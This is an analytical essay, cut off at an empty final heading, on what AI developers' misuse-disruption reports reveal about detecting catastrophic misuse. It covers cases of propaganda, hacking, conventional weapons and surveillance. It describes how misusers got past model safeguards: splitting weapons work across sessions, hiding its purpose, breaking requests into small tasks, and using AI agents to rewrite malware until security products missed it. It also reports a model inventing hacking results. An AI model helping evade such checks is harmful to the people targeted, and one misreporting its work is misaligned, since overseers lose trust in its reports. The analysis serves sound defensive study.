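# What AI developers' misuse-disruption reports reveal about defences against catastrophic misuse

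## What the reports are and the question they raise

A misuse-disruption report is a developer's public account of people or groups it detected misusing its AI models and cut off. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published such reports since February 2024. Google, which makes the Gemini models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, began publishing them in 2025. The reports cover actors ranging from romance scammers to state spies. Investigators call each one a threat actor, meaning a person or group that tries to use a system for harm. A disruption is the developer's action against a threat actor, usually banning every account the developer can link to them.

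Developers and governments also worry about a much rarer user, someone who wants a model's help to kill very large numbers of people. The reports make up much of the public record of developers catching people who misuse their models. So it matters whether catching scammers and spies is evidence that developers would catch this person too.

### One entry from start to finish

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) is a typical entry. It describes a Russian influence operation, a covert and deceptive campaign to sway opinion or politics, under four headings: Actor, Behavior, Completions and Impact.

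In the first case, OpenAI traced the activity to Russia and judged it consistent with the work of a marketing company. OpenAI had disrupted the same operation before and written about it in October 2024. The operators had since returned and were again filling websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK with content.

The behaviour was mostly office work. An operator would paste in a long Russian text, ask ChatGPT to turn it into a script for a short news video, have it translated into French, and then ask for hashtags and a description that search engines would rank well. In the more elaborate cases, the operators cut the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each, apparently to use in another company's video generator, which OpenAI could not identify. The completions (the model's outputs) were French articles praising Russia's role in Africa, English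 articles criticising Ukraine, and advertising for Russian firms, including an unlicensed gambling business. The advertising is part of why OpenAI thought the operators were a company working for hire.

Stop News had a small audience. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most successful post had four retweets. Its AI-generated newsreader had about 1,900 followers each on YouTube and TikTok, and one clip reached 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that other people had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. In 2024 it put Stop News in Category 3, largely because of apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that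 the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to plant content on those sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered its rating to Category 2.

OpenAI reported banning "a set of accounts", but did not say how many there were, what first drew its investigators' attention, or how long the accounts had been active. Readers can recognise Stop News without these details, but they would need them to judge how well OpenAI detects misuse in general.

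Other developers' entries have much the same parts. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes one in which a hacking group based in China used Gemini to compile information on individuals in Pakistan, and Google disabled the assets associated with the group. Anthropic's cyber entries give more technical detail and include "indicators of compromise", traces such as web addresses that other defenders can look for in their own systems.

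### From state hackers to seven kinds of harm

The series began in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed that they had shut down accounts tied to state hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) followed in May and covered propaganda. OpenAI reported that its services had not significantly increased the audience of those operations. In February 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish reports on its disruptions. A report with the same title that October (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) gave a running total of more than 40 disrupted networks.

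OpenAI published again in February, June, August and October 2026. The newest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), describes a Russian campaign that used a fake think tank and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5, its highest rating so far. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

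Google's first report on the misuse of Gemini came out in January 2025 from its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers across the internet. The group now publishes a regular AI Threat Tracker. The latest edition, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out on 16 November, ten weeks after the September edition. Its subtitle is "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" ("agentic" describes AI that carries out long tasks with little supervision). The tracker is broader than a pure misuse-disruption report because it also covers the abuse of other companies' AI tools. Google can describe an attacker who uses a rival's model but cannot close that attacker's account.

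Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November 2025. Its newest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, fraud, surveillance, work on conventional weapons, the misuse of biology, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission). This range is much wider than in 2024, when the subject was state hackers.

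### Why developers publish

The companies say they publish mostly to warn others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), from February, notes that threat actors seldom keep to one platform and do not always keep to one AI model. Each company therefore sees only part of an operation, and a published account can help another company recognise the part it sees. This seems to happen. When Anthropic described how Russian spies had tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, it could point to a report on the same method that Microsoft's threat-intelligence team had published in July 2026. The correction to Stop News's rating also came from outsiders who had kept investigating after OpenAI published its findings.

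Developers say the reports are also meant for governments. In February 2025, Nimmo and colleagues described the reports as supporting efforts by "U.S. and allied governments" and industry to prevent abuse. Anthropic hopes to give governments and civil society a clearer view of emerging threats, and says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services.

Deterrence may be another motive for publishing these reports, although OpenAI and Anthropic do not list it among their aims. The Stop News operation offers a little evidence on whether publication deters. VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. But the operators carried on with text, and with video made on other companies' tools, so exposure seems to have changed their methods without stopping them.

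Developers also have reputational, commercial and political interests in these reports. Nimmo and colleagues opened the February 2025 report with OpenAI's policy case for "democratic AI" and credited the company's own innovations for its investigative tools. Google accompanied its November 2026 tracker with *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post promoting a Gemini-based security product. In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI described Chinese-origin campaigns against the company itself and against the building of American data centres, on which its business depends. It conceded that it had found no meaningful spread beyond the campaigns' own activity.

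None of this makes the cases untrue, but it gives the companies, which select the cases themselves, reasons to prefer those in which their investigators look good. The companies also cannot write up threat actors they never noticed. Anthropic has still published some very unflattering cases, in which criminals used Claude and stole enormous amounts of data. It also warned readers that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel.

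### Three levels of misuse, and three terms

The cases differ so much in severity that grouping them together obscures the question they raise. Nuisance-level misuse is abuse that society can absorb in any single instance, such as spam, most scams and low-reach propaganda. Stop News is one example. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes another, a scam ring that lured men in Indonesia with a fake dating service and persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions". According to internal messages, the ring took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. "Nuisance" describes only the harm to society, since a victim may lose savings he cannot replace.

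Serious misuse, such as espionage, mass data theft or conventional weapons work, does grave but limited harm. For example, Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the targets of the hotel Wi-Fi spies, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also found that the spies had taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

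Catastrophic misuse is the use of AI to try to cause mass death or comparable harm, where even one success is intolerable. An example is asking a model for help to start an epidemic. The biological cases that Anthropic has reported need separate discussion, including how close any of them came to this level.

These levels rank misuse by how much harm a missed case could do, regardless of the skill of the person behind it. An incompetent amateur may be engaged in catastrophic misuse, and a professional spy only in serious misuse.

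The obvious measure of a defence is therefore its catch rate, the share of all attempts of a given kind that the developer detects and stops before they cause harm. If ten scam rings try to use a model and the developer stops six of them in time, its catch rate for scam rings is 60 per cent. Its catch rate for spies could be higher or lower. Anthropic disrupted the hotel Wi-Fi operation only after the spies had copied mailboxes and identity records, so the disruption does not count as a catch for those thefts.

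The harm from undetected misuse depends partly on uplift, which is how much more a threat actor can do with the model than without it. A propagandist who writes slightly smoother French has gained little. Anthropic assesses uplift by looking at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. OpenAI's investigators have tended to find it modest. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat-intelligence engineering, told reporters that its cases showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. By contrast, Anthropic's September 2026 account describes individual operators sustaining campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people.

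A safety classifier is an automated filter that scores requests or answers for prohibited content and can block or flag them. It can act on a single message within moments, while the work behind a published case is slower and involves people. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's team operates, lists the steps: detect concerning activity, investigate it, attribute it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers and other safeguards, and share them when relevant. The two kinds of defence inform each other, but if a classifier blocks a request and the user gives up, there may never be a case to publish.

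### Two readings of the same catches

One way to read the reports is as evidence that developers' detection systems work and would also catch a catastrophic attempt. Public reporting links the hotel Wi-Fi spies to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, and staying hidden is a large part of such a group's job. The operators in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) used VPNs to disguise their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. OpenAI banned them anyway and, by tracing their social media posts, uncovered a sham research institute. The argument is that if people with training and perhaps a state behind them cannot stay hidden, a lone amateur planning to kill people should find it harder still. Developers also have good reason to watch most closely for the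 most harmful misuse, and they can use each case they investigate to improve their safeguards.

The other reading is that the reports mainly show which actors are easy to catch. Propagandists have to publish, so an investigator can compare what the model wrote with what appeared online. A scam ring has to work through hundreds of targets and repeats itself in the process. An operation that returns after a ban tends to resemble its earlier version, as Stop News did. Even the Russian spies used AI at every stage of their work, which left investigators a lot to find. A person planning one act of mass harm might not need to do any of this. He could ask the model for comparatively little, in terms close to those of legitimate research, and publish nothing. On this view, catching state spies does not show that developers would catch a lone amateur, because the spies' skill did not stop them from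 leaving plenty of evidence.

The two readings imply different mixes of cases in the reports. If detection works on all kinds of misusers, conspicuous and inconspicuous ones should both appear, roughly in proportion to their numbers. The inconspicuous ones would be people with one account and few requests, unknown to earlier investigators, and some would have been stopped before they did any damage. If the reports mostly reflect who is easy to catch, the cases should cluster around heavy users, public output, linked accounts and actors investigators already knew, and inconspicuous misusers should be rare in the reports however many exist.

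This test has three weaknesses. Loud actors may be more common than quiet ones, in which case both readings predict many of them in the reports. Developers also choose notable cases to publish, so they might regularly catch quiet misusers without ever reporting one. Finally, an absence of catastrophic attempts from the reports would fit either reading, since it could mean that nobody tried, that a classifier blocked the attempts, or that the company failed to notice them.

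## Who was caught and how much harm they did

OpenAI's early reports suggest that developers mostly catch nuisances. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of the five influence operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report got beyond the second of the Breakout Scale's six steps. A year later the range was wider, but much of the activity was still petty. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes ten operations that OpenAI had disrupted in three months. One was a spam operation by a marketing company in the Philippines. Another was a Chinese network that used ChatGPT to write critical comments about a Taiwanese strategy game, and then a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

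OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, or about two a month. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster. The hacking cases in that report fit this description. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) mentions Russian-language groups trying to refine credential stealers and remote-access trojans, types of malware much older than chatbots. Scams and propaganda were still the main kinds of misuse OpenAI reported in 2026, accounting for seven of the eight case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

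The count of 40 networks is a poor measure of harm, because a "network" can be one man with a few accounts or an office with hundreds of staff. It is also out of date. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* still gave the figure as "more than 40" in August 2026.

By contrast, most of the hacking, surveillance and weapons cases Anthropic has published involve serious misuse. In several, the victims had already lost a great deal before Anthropic acted.

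| Report | Kind of misuse | Actors | Reported outcome | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Propaganda | Five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | None above Category 2, according to Dark Reading | Nuisance |
| Google, January 2025 | Support for hacking | Government-backed groups | Faster routine work, no new capabilities | Serious aims, little uplift |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Propaganda, scams, intelligence gathering | Ten operations, four of them probably Chinese, according to KIOS | Accounts banned, real-world effects often unclear | Mostly nuisance |
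| Anthropic, August 2025 | Data theft and extortion | One criminal operator | At least 17 organisations hit | Serious |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Espionage | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Serious |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Scams, propaganda, intimidation of dissidents | Scam rings, a Chinese law enforcement official and others | From thousands of dollars a day in scam income to threats against exiles | Mixed |
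| OpenAI, June 2026 | Propaganda | Chinese-origin accounts | Category 1 | Nuisance |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Propaganda through a fake think tank | Russian operators | Low Category 3 | Nuisance |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Hacking | Russian spies, extortion gangs, a lone activist, Chinese students | Mass theft from governments and companies | Serious |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Surveillance | State agencies and their contractors | A national interception system in Mali, still deployed | Serious |
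| Anthropic, September 2026 | Conventional weapons | Three operations in China, two in Russia, one in Yemen | One rocket test, apparently failed | Serious |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Propaganda | Russian and Iranian operators | Categories 5 and 4, according to CNA | Nuisance to serious |

### How far the propaganda spread

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo devised it before he became OpenAI's principal investigator, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published it in 2020. The categories work roughly like this:

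- Category 1: the campaign stays within one community on one platform.
- Category 2: it reaches several communities on one platform, or one community across several platforms.
- Category 3: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Category 4: it leaves social media and appears in mainstream media.
- Category 5: politicians, celebrities or other prominent people pick it up.
- Category 6: it triggers a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence.

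Most influence operations received low ratings. The Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", got the lowest, Category 1, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report: one in Category 1, three in Category 2, three in Category 3 and one in Category 4. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran the Category 4 operation. He used Claude to produce material for daily broadcasts on a local FM station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Much of the operation's reach came from the station and would have existed without Claude.

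OpenAI's only Category 5 case is the Russian campaign with the fake think tank. OpenAI named the campaign Dark Clark after Mia Clark, a woman the operators had invented. Under her name they ran a "Social Research Center" that supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America. They paid local researchers and directed their work, and OpenAI believes the researchers did not know who employed them. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research.

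The high rating came from a different part of the campaign. The operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools complied. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet, Extra, reported one such event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning professed supporters of Bandera from entering Poland.

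The operators tried similar tricks elsewhere. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків* reports a claim that they had persuaded schools in Ecuador, again by forged email, to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, founder of the private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found Ecuadorian news reports that matched the claim, and a denial from the education ministry. In Bolivia, the campaign used a fake recording of a water company employee warning that supplies might be cut off and a state of emergency declared.

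It is much less clear that ChatGPT made any of this possible. The operators used it mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. The campaign got its reach from forged emails, paid staff and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. Category 5 describes the reach of the whole campaign, and a developer could ban every account involved without removing most of what produced that reach.

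The Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, was also a Russian front posing as a research body. Its operators copied research instead of paying for it. OpenAI sampled 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from real academics, as Tom's Hardware reported. One paper on migration policy carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site. Although those posts drew few views, OpenAI gave the operation a middling rating, at the lower end of Category 3, partly because it had Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

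The Iranian operation that OpenAI reported alongside Dark Clark is better evidence of uplift. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* calls it Bogus Bylines and reports ratings of Category 4 for nearly 100 articles placed under invented journalists' names and Category 2 for social media comments that few people read. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given these operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled with this a few years ago. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) had already described a Chinese actor who got long anti-American articles into mainstream Latin American media, so placing articles in real outlets was not new.

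The Breakout Scale measures audience size, so it also misses some kinds of harm that need no audience, such as a campaign to frighten one exile. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a Chinese law enforcement official who used the chatbot as a kind of diary. His notes described hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts working against dissidents abroad. The operators allegedly posed as American immigration officials to warn one dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law. In another case, they posted a false obituary and photographs of a gravestone for a dissident who was alive.

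Anthropic reported a comparable case, in which operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude to imitate a real activist, hold live conversations with his contacts, and compile profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories. Anthropic rated this Category 2. The people profiled could be in grave danger whatever the size of the operation's audience, so it would be a mistake to treat every influence operation as a nuisance.

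### Theft and espionage

The first Anthropic case that clearly belongs in the serious class is from August 2025. A single criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. He stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting files as a ransomware gang would. Claude helped decide which data to take, examined victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000.

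In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The operators posed as security testers and used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. It also said that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

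Ten months later Anthropic wrote that this way of working had spread to every class of hacker it investigated. Its most detailed example is GTG-20006, the Russian spies who tampered with hotel Wi-Fi. They automated most of an intrusion, from registering web addresses to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files, and stepped in mostly to adjust the workflows. When a security product recognised a piece of their malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders normally slow intruders down by learning to recognise their tools, and Anthropic is concerned that intruders can now get around this with very little effort.

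The spies mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and the drone industry. In a war, information stolen from such targets can get people killed. The spies copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart to learn about its suppliers and an unannounced product. They took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former high-ranking Ukrainian officials.

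Criminals seeking money did comparable damage. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate breached a software company and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

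Some of the people behind such campaigns had few resources. A lone French-speaking activist broke into the systems of at least 14 political and media organisations and built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement he opposed. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates.

Anthropic notes, however, that none of these operations depended on a technique new to defenders, and that more automation did not always mean more harm. In several of the worst breaches, a person directed every step. AI mainly made the labour cheaper, which is close to OpenAI's remark about old playbooks. The two companies differ more about how much this matters. Cheaper labour lets data thieves reach more victims, but propagandists use it to produce more posts that few people read.

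Google's reports show a similar change. In January 2025, Google reported that government-backed hackers were using Gemini for research, translation and fixing code, but had not gained new capabilities. In November 2025, it described malware that sent requests to a language model while running on a victim's machine, including one program that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. That program relied on another company's openly available model.

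### Weapons and surveillance

Anthropic reports six cases involving conventional weapons, a newer category. The clearest is GTG-87001, a cell in northern Yemen that was working on three weapons at once. The first was a guided rocket steered by the kind of computer found in a phone, with a homing system for the last part of its flight. The second was a multi-stage ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. The third was a family of missiles, one version of which was meant to glide to its target at hypersonic speed. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen, but Anthropic does not say that the cell belonged to it.

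The cell had hardware and some expertise, and it used Claude Code in place of software engineers to work on guidance, navigation and control software, which tracks a flying vehicle's position and keeps it stable and on course. The members ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the first one's code. They also had Claude run a flight simulation.

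Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but enough got through for the work to continue. The members concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole project. At some point they test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed. Anthropic infers this because the members returned within hours and asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong.

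Anthropic found the cell through its own investigations into suspected weapons work, banned the accounts and passed information to public- and private-sector partners. It has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but by the time it banned them, the members had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

The outcome is therefore hard to judge. Anthropic caught the cell and may well have slowed it down, but it stepped in after a live test, and nothing in its account suggests that the safeguards caused the rocket to fail. If the first test had worked, the same record of blocked and answered requests would look much worse. Anthropic also concedes that it saw only part of the programme, so the importance of Claude's contribution is uncertain.

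The other five cases range from building weapons to paperwork:

- A small team of Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed it to choose targets, including people, and to order detonation without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards.
- A Chinese defence researcher built software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Partway through, he changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.
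- Another actor in China drafted a specification for a system to intercept torpedoes, with a technical proposal of more than 200 pages.
- A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries for goods with military uses, and told his director in writing that the aim was to get round European trade controls.
- A Chinese defence writer compiled briefings on foreign microwave weapons and the companies that supply their parts.

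These cases vary widely in how worrying they are. The last consists of research in public sources, which a diligent analyst could have done without AI, though more slowly. The drone project is more alarming in design, but Anthropic reports no working swarm and could not verify the team's claims of Russian state funding.

One of the surveillance cases involves a system that is already in use. A consultant in Bamako, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to engineer a system that covers all three of the country's mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. It produces an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the consultant removed the warrant requirement for these dossiers at the operator's request. Human rights groups have documented the detention and abduction of journalists and opposition figures by Malian security services. Anthropic banned the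 consultant, which ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the system itself, because it runs on local machines with a local AI model.

### What outsiders could check

Propaganda is the easiest misuse for outsiders to verify, because its authors publish it. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman whom the Burke Institute listed as an author, and she had not known the site was using her name. Two other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that at least three of the council's current and former experts appeared on the site and that none had heard of it. The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank. In the Iranian case, WXXI News reports that NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors on one site, Middle East Monitor.

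These checks confirm that the fake authors and copied papers existed, but not who was behind them, because OpenAI holds the evidence linking articles to particular ChatGPT accounts.

Other developers and investigators outside the industry can sometimes help with that part. Nimmo and colleagues linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier under the name "A2Z". Anthropic says that a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project on the mercenary group, led it to the radio operation in Bangui, and that the project independently confirmed who was involved.

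A harder problem is that some of the evidence of harm comes from the misusers themselves, who have obvious reasons to exaggerate their success when writing to bosses or clients. A developer reading their chats sees the exaggeration first. CNA reported that Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America they could claim credit for, whether or not they had been involved. The Iranian operators used a misleading calculation to inflate their social media results. A Turkish firm that built an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify. OpenAI rightly rated Dark Clark on the episodes it could match to public sources, but this method works only where public evidence exists. For another operation, which used a supposed news outlet called Focus Lens News, OpenAI could rate the public posts but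 had too little evidence to assess the covert approaches to individuals.

Hacking cases leave fewer public traces, which was the main complaint about the GTG-1002 report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the report for including no indicators of compromise, which other defenders needed to test Anthropic's story. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to obey them more than anyone else can. Anthropic admitted that Claude invented results and that most of the intrusions failed, which partly answers Tentler's objection but not Beaumont's. The September 2026 report publishes indicators for several of its hacking cases, including malware names and the addresses from which attackers operated, so other companies can check at least part of those accounts against their own records.

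The weapons cases are the hardest to check. Anthropic names no companies or individuals in the Yemeni case and gives no date or place for the rocket test. The company points out that governments and United Nations panels have uncovered this sort of work in the past from recovered hardware and public sources. Such investigators might eventually corroborate some of Anthropic's account. For now the public has only the company's word, and the best reason to believe it is that Anthropic reports that safeguards partly failed, which a company inventing a flattering story would probably have left out.

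### How far the record has moved

Most of what developers published in 2024 was about nuisances, and so is a large part of what OpenAI still publishes. That is no longer true of the record as a whole in 2026. Spies have stolen military technology, criminals have taken millions of people's data, and a weapons cell has tested a rocket after getting help from a commercial chatbot. Anthropic has also published five biological cases, but it does not present any of them as a proven attempt at an attack.

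This does not show that serious misuse has risen, because Anthropic picks notable cases rather than typical ones, so their severity reflects its staff's choices as well as what users did. The reports also cover more subjects than they used to, and a report that covers weapons for the first time will contain more weapons cases than earlier ones even if users' behaviour hasn't changed. The evidence for a change is better in hacking. Anthropic has described several unconnected groups using the same automated methods within a year of GTG-1002, but it has published no figures on how common such groups are among the users it bans.

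Developers have caught capable people doing grave harm, so the reports cannot be dismissed on the grounds that developers catch only people who hardly matter. However, most of those capable people were also heavy users of the models.

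## How misuse is detected and which actors that favours

Heavy users are easier to catch because heavy use produces most of the clues a developer works with. Anthropic gets its leads from automated detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Each kind of lead depends on the misuser taking a particular action, and some misusers could achieve their aim without taking it.

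### What users type

The most direct sign of misuse is the content of a request. A safety classifier can detect misuse from a single message if the message looks harmful and falls within a category the classifier covers. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Staff were worried by the proposed research and its link to a military institute. They investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Detection based on content is the most promising kind for rare, extremely dangerous requests because it works even if the user never sends another one.

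Classifiers do much less well when each message looks harmless. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the developer broke the work into small tasks. Anthropic had similar trouble with a Moscow procurement manager trying to get round European trade controls, because each of his requests for price quotes and supplier searches seemed mundane.

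Repetition can also reveal misuse. A man in Bangladesh who ran a fake-news operation used a program that repeatedly asked Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts at a time, through 29 accounts. A Kenyan operator asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets. A marketing office could have sent any one of these requests, but few would send so many on such subjects. OpenAI's investigators work in a similar way. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues wrote that they focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This method depends on a misuser sending enough requests to form a pattern.

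Many misusers also tell the model what they are doing. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The Chinese network that attacked a Taiwanese game had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how its members had set up and run the operation. According to Nimmo and colleagues, the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the procedures in the review. One of its users claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who uploaded a work report on how they planned to build social media accounts that platforms would not detect.

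Somebody who wants a chatbot to write a good report for his boss has to tell it what he did. The Russian operators behind Dark Clark did this constantly. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told WXXI News that they were using AI to save effort "in the same way that a lot of us use AI", and that this helped to get them caught. A person working alone has no boss to report to and no client to bill, so he has much less reason to write down what he did.

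### Accounts, payments and shared equipment

A developer can also look for signs of misuse in account details, such as the email address, phone number, payment card and internet connection. Users in countries where a service is unavailable are especially exposed, because they have to disguise their location to use it. Anthropic can require proof of identity when an account appears to be operating from China, Russia or Iran, or to be reselling access, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

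Bulk users leave more of these traces because they need thousands of accounts. In its investigation of distillation, Anthropic attributed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The operators used throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies, which are intermediary computers that hide where traffic comes from. Anthropic looks for such irregularities and tries to trace them to one organisation so that it can act against the whole network at once.

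These checks can catch people whose requests do not trigger a block. In May 2026, two researchers who had used Claude for work on toxins lost their accounts for evading regional restrictions, after the biological classifier had let most of their work through. But somebody in a supported country who pays for an ordinary subscription with their own card gives the developer no such reason to investigate.

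Once investigators find one bad account, they search for others that share its connections, equipment or habits. A French advertising agency ran about 70 supposedly independent news sites, and Anthropic tied them to a single Claude account because they all shared the same hosting set-up. In another investigation, two groups of accounts linked to Chinese security bodies used the same exit point on a commercial VPN. One reseller logged in through the same proxies as a ring of already banned accounts.

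A misuser leaves this kind of trail only if they use several accounts or share infrastructure with someone the developer already knows about. Large operations usually do both, but one person with one account may do neither. Even within a group, most accounts can look innocent. The Russian freelancers who designed a drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs.

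### Tips and public traces

Outsiders supplied the lead in two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. One lead was the tip about the radio station in Bangui. The other came from OpenAI, which had seen operators returning to its own service and warned Anthropic. Anthropic's investigators then found the Kenyan campaign. Anthropic attributes the other seven discoveries to its own detections and investigations. That is a decent record for internal detection, but nobody knows how many operations neither Anthropic nor its partners noticed.

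Outsiders can only send tips about what they can see, and propaganda is published for people to see. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's text exactly. OpenAI counted 220 comments that the Chinese network had generated about a video attacking Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments, so Nimmo and colleagues concluded that the network had probably written most of them. Hackers leave malware and logs on their victims' machines. Somebody planning an act of mass harm may have published nothing and have no victims, in which case a tip would have to come from an acquaintance, a supplier or another AI company.

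Developers don't always need public output to detect misuse, though it helps. Anthropic notes that a social media company usually sees an influence operation only once its posts are circulating, whereas an AI developer may see the planning. Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance platform aimed at users in Iran and the Gulf while it was still being piloted. When OpenAI intervened against the Chinese comment network, it likewise thought the network was at an early stage. Developers therefore catch some operations early, but even in these cases the operators had already used the model for sustained work.

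### What investigators add

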